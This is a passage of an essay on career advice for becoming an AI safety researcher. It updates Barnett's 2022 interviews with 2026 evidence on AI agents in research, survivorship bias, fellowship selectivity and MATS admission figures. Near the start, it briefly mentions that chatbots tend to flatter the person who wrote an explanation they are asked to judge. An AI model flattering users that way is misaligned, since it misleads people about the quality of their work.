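The list of software libraries is therefore the most dated part of the advice. A newcomer no longer needs to learn React before building a website to collect data, and can leave most of the plotting code to an AI agent. Understanding how training works has kept more of its value, because somebody still has to notice when an agent's plausible code does the wrong thing. In 2025 Nanda still wanted beginners to write a small language model from scratch to build intuition, using AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. He also suggested they explain a technique to a chatbot and ask for criticism, pretending somebody else wrote the explanation so the chatbot wouldn't flatter them.

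Part of research taste has already been automated too. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended machine learning problems. The model proposed experiments and a separate, fixed coding agent ran them, so that coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. The 24 human experts used the same coding agent and had the same limit of 40 hours on one graphics processor. The best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 for the model and $9,123 for an expert.

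That covers much of what Nanda means by taste but very little of what Barnett means, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves. The problems could also be scored quickly and reliably. On versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method, the two models tested did about half as well or worse, though with so few tasks the drop wasn't statistically significant. Pre-paradigmatic safety research is usually messier, since people may not agree on what would count as progress.

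None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions did either, so the AI result is weaker evidence of a human advantage than it sounds.

The experts did have a clear advantage in checking their results. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied from one run to the next, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. Barnett gives little advice on this kind of checking, which is probably the most important thing for a 2026 reader to add to his list. Nanda had already made it a theme in 2025 in *My research process*, where he warns that researchers who aren't sceptical enough don't feel that anything is wrong, so they have to work actively at making their results robust.

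Barnett's advice on taste has aged better than his advice on tools, though that may change. People still seem to choose most research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it for possible directions, but when developing a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's own researchers complained about their agents' judgement. But they also said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped to produce key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and one had "no confidence" that the human edge in ideas would last.

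AI may also make taste harder to acquire. Barnett and Nanda both expect people to learn it by doing research, often under a mentor, and junior researchers traditionally got that practice by doing the tasks that agents now do. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, told Palazzolo of The Information that for most tasks he would choose OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern. But newcomers with access to a good agent can try far more of their own ideas than the interviewees could in 2022, and they can start without waiting for an internship.

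## How readers used the post, and what it can tell a newcomer

In the comments under *How to become an AI safety researcher*, one reader said they had compared their own record with these "success stories" and noted where it matched and where they needed to catch up. Another reader asked whether the advice covered machine learning engineers and research engineers, but got no answer in the thread. Much of the programming advice does apply to them, but Barnett doesn't identify any of the eleven interviewees as an engineer, so the career histories help them less. Castaing (2026) wrote *How to be an AI safety research engineer* for this group. Castaing first suggests working out which safety problems one cares about, because hiring managers have little interest in a good engineer who cares about none of them.

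There isn't much evidence of use beyond these comments. The EA Forum's topic page *AI safety resources and materials* lists the post with 114 points, a score based on readers' votes. A step-by-step guide by Charlie Rogers-Smith, published less than eight weeks later, has 270 points on the same page. In June 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* recommended eight pieces of advice from researchers, including one by Perez, whom Barnett had interviewed, but not Barnett's post. The post is also missing from a similar 80,000 Hours list, *Technical AI safety upskilling resources*. Linsefors, who maintains a large collection of links for people entering the field, refers newcomers to Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave for career advice.

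There is no evidence that the post shaped a course or another guide, or changed how people enter the field, though readers may have benefited from it without commenting or linking to it.

### Do career histories amount to advice?

A software professional raised the main objection. They first asked whether Barnett was recommending that readers get a similar degree. Barnett replied, "Not exactly," but said it seemed useful to know what other people had done if you wanted to do similar work. He added that he didn't want everybody to do the same thing or think the same way.

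The commenter thought the post could still lead people to choose the wrong path. Its title begins "How to become" and its first heading is "Paths into AI safety", so readers will expect to learn how to become a safety researcher. The commenter said that many people with impressive software careers have computer science degrees but wouldn't advise others to get one. People often asked the commenter how they had become a "CTO as a service" (a chief technology officer for hire). They had done it through a lot of embedded programming (writing software for the chips inside devices), which they wouldn't recommend to anyone.

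The commenter was right about the title. Barnett does warn about survivorship bias near the top, but the warning doesn't help readers work out which steps in a history mattered. An invented example shows how far wrong they could go. Suppose 1,000 people want to become safety researchers, and each starts in one of two ways:

| Invented example | People who tried it | Became researchers | Success rate |
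|---|---|---|---|
| Summer workshop | 800 | 40 | 5% |
| Independent project | 200 | 20 | 10% |

The independent project worked twice as often as the workshop, but two-thirds of the 60 successful people had attended the workshop, because four times as many people tried that route. Somebody who interviewed eleven of the 60 at random would meet about seven workshop graduates, and might well wrongly conclude that a workshop was the best way into the field.

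Bayes' theorem gives the relation between the two numbers:

P(success | route) = P(route | success) × P(success) / P(route)

For the workshop, that is 2/3 × 0.06 / 0.8 = 0.05. Interviews with successful people can help estimate only the first term on the right, the share of successes who took the route. A newcomer would also need to know how many people tried to enter the field, how many of them succeeded and how many took each route. Barnett didn't have those numbers, and probably nobody did in 2022.

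Even with the success rates in the table, a newcomer wouldn't know which route to choose, because people who can finish a project on their own may already be better researchers and might have done just as well at the workshop.

The same difficulty affects the figures programmes publish now. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency or security. This is at least a success rate for people who took the route, but MATS selected them for their promise, and many might have entered the field anyway. A comparison with applicants who narrowly missed a place would be much more informative. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 alumni of several fellowships, but leaves open how many still work in safety one, two or three years later. The dataset also leaves out rejected applicants.

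A single history can still show that something is possible, as Turner's does for changing PhD topic. A history is also more convincing when it shows how one step led to the next, as Kumar's does for his MIRI workshop. Turner's reading of Harry Potter fan fiction is much more like the commenter's embedded programming than like Kumar's workshop.

### What the work is like

A second post from the Nonlinear project, published about a year after the interviews, described the daily work of ten of the eleven interviewees, all except Gates. It was meant to help readers judge whether they'd enjoy the job. Those who liked the sound of the best parts and could put up with the worst might be suited to it.

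Perez, for example, divided his projects into three phases. He spent about a month reading, taking notes and talking to people about what to do next. Then he wrote code and ran experiments for one to six months, until something worked or he decided to change direction. If something worked, he spent about another month running the final experiments and writing the paper. A successful project therefore took roughly three to eight months, which gives a newcomer an idea of the pace of research.

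Wentworth had recently started doing his whiteboard work with a partner, David Lorell. Wentworth explained the mathematics as he went, while Lorell asked for examples and clarifications and asked how each step fitted into the bigger picture. Wentworth estimated that this made him two to five times as productive at theoretical work. This is only his impression, but it is surprising from an independent researcher, and it suggests that newcomers who work alone should find someone to explain their ideas to.

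As a PhD student, Hendrycks did little coding and spent much of his time managing other people's projects. Casper read at least one paper a day and took notes, a habit that many interviewees had recommended in the first post.

Several people disliked not knowing what to do next. Wentworth didn't enjoy being stuck on one problem for a long time. Saunders became anxious when a project might be going nowhere, and he liked coming up with ideas more than choosing between them. Kumar sometimes flitted between options because none seemed quite right. Other complaints are common in most office jobs. Shovelain disliked bureaucracy, Turner disliked unimportant emails and meetings, and Emmons disliked fixing the font sizes in his figures.

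One reader commented that the post had helped them imagine the work and made them a bit more likely to do it. Survivorship bias applies here too, since people who couldn't stand being stuck may have left before anyone interviewed them. But the bias matters less when readers use the post to judge whether the work would suit them, because someone who hates the idea of spending a day at a whiteboard has learned something useful regardless of how Barnett chose his interviewees.

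### A guide with thresholds

Rogers-Smith's *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* instead describes the types of job, what each requires, and how readers can tell whether they are close to meeting those requirements. His thresholds include two mentioned earlier, the publications needed for a decent chance at a top-20 machine learning PhD and DeepMind's test of reproducing a typical paper in a few hundred hours. He also quotes Andy Jones of Anthropic, who asked whether a candidate could write a new feature for a major machine learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work. A Redwood Research staff member thought that anyone who could implement a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, should probably already be talking to Redwood.

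Rogers-Smith warns that Jones's test describes someone Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in the first week. It doesn't measure whether a beginner could reach that level. The warning matters because a newcomer could easily take a hiring threshold as a reason to give up.

He suggests small trials for people without a track record. A would-be theorist could spend about 50 hours reading about a topic and another 50 trying to say something new about it. He tells them not to conclude much if they have little to say, since the aim is to find out whether they enjoy the work and it feels productive. He also recommends asking researchers for an honest opinion, and making it easy for them to say no by stressing how helpful it would be to switch early to something else.

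He says undergraduates who want a PhD should try to get research experience in the summers after the second and third years of a four-year degree, because papers that come out after they apply won't count. He admits that getting two publications by then takes luck, and suggests a year or more as a research assistant for those who don't manage it.

The guide is weakest on theory, which Rogers-Smith apologises several times for not knowing much about. Barnett's post is stronger here because Wentworth, Turner and Kumar had all done theoretical work. Its advice on working in a pre-paradigmatic field is more help to a theorist than most of the guide. The histories also show how people changed their minds, got to know researchers and found jobs, which a list of requirements leaves out. But readers can use the guide to judge whether they are ready to apply, and they can't use the histories for that.

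Rogers-Smith's guide also had a clear influence. *AI safety researcher career review*, an earlier article from 80,000 Hours, made it the top recommendation for readers who already knew the subject well. The organisation later based much of its full career review on the guide and repeated the same thresholds. In that review, 80,000 Hours filled part of the gap on theory with four signs of fit from the Alignment Research Center, which was willing to hire people with no research background:

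- creativity, such as having ideas for solving the field's open problems;
- experience of designing algorithms, proving theorems or formalising concepts;
- broad knowledge of mathematics and computer science;
- having thought a lot about alignment.

80,000 Hours also warns that many people find it hard to learn without structure or a mentor. A newcomer who had read only Turner's history might think self-study is the normal way to start.

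Thresholds go out of date too. Reproducing a paper was a good test of an engineer in 2022, when applicants had to write the code themselves. Applicants can now give much of that work to an AI agent, so an employer learns less about them from a finished reproduction.

### Getting into a programme in 2026

Some of the programmes that the eleven attended no longer exist. FHI has closed, along with its internship and research scholars programme. MIRI's recent offer to newcomers reflects its move into policy. According to Barnett's Forum posts, its Technical Governance Team planned an eight-week fellowship for 2026 with a stipend of $1,200 a week. The team wanted only 5 to 20 fellows, and one of its main aims was to find people to hire. CHAI still has its internship and now also offers a research fellowship.

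Newcomers have more programmes to choose from than the interviewees did. Besides CHAI's, 80,000 Hours lists fellowships and courses from Anthropic, MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR, Pivotal, ARENA, Cambridge ERA AI and the Global AI Safety Fellowship. MATS had its largest cohort yet in summer 2026 and has since moved to three cohorts a year. Applications for summer 2027 open on 17 December 2026. According to MATS, fellows get a $19,200 stipend, free housing and $24,000 worth of computing.

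Getting into MATS is hard. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*. Language models removed those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and scored the rest. In the final stage, 1,059 people applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers, to roughly 5.5% of all applicants, or one in nine of those in the final stage. Of the 108 people who accepted, 40 went to their first-choice mentor or group.

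In the MATS scoring formula for applicants who wanted to do empirical research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Machine learning engineering was half of the technical part and mathematics a fifth, so mathematics made up 7% of the total. MATS also multiplied the research score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience was in a distant field, so someone with otherwise perfect marks would have scored 80%. Gates, who came from neuroscience, and Kumar, who came from formal verification, might both have lost points under such a rule.

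Other figures are rougher but consistent with this. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, had heard that the acceptance rate for one MATS cohort was 8%. yeedrag spent 22 hours on the application, including 13 on questions for particular mentors and three on a work test, and didn't get an offer. However, yeedrag could reuse many of the answers for other fellowships, which ask similar questions.

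*Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that full-time, paid fellowships accept 3% to 10% of applicants. It also suggests, on anecdotal evidence, that the median successful applicant has a first-author paper at a top machine learning conference or the equivalent. If so, a typical fellow now has a stronger publication record than Rogers-Smith thought a student needed in 2022 for a decent chance at a top-20 PhD. Barnett gives no admission rates for the programmes his interviewees attended, so we can't say exactly how much harder entry has become.

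Applying to several programmes can give someone a better chance of an offer than the acceptance rate at any one of them suggests. An applicant with a 5% chance at each of five programmes would have a 23% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. They aren't, because an application that is too weak for one programme is often too weak for the others. Strong applicants therefore have much better odds than the average suggests, and weak ones have worse.

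Most applicants still have to plan for rejection. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) says that each fellowship turns away hundreds of people, and sometimes thousands. In the comments on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* (2026), a reader argued that an organisation with 300 to 500 applicants for a job can take the very best and turn away others who are about as capable. Some of them eventually give up and take a job in another field because they need work.

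Barnett has also noticed how selective the field has become. He wrote that MATS "has a very high bar these days". He was glad there were "knock-off MATS" programmes, which let people who missed that bar show they could do valuable work.
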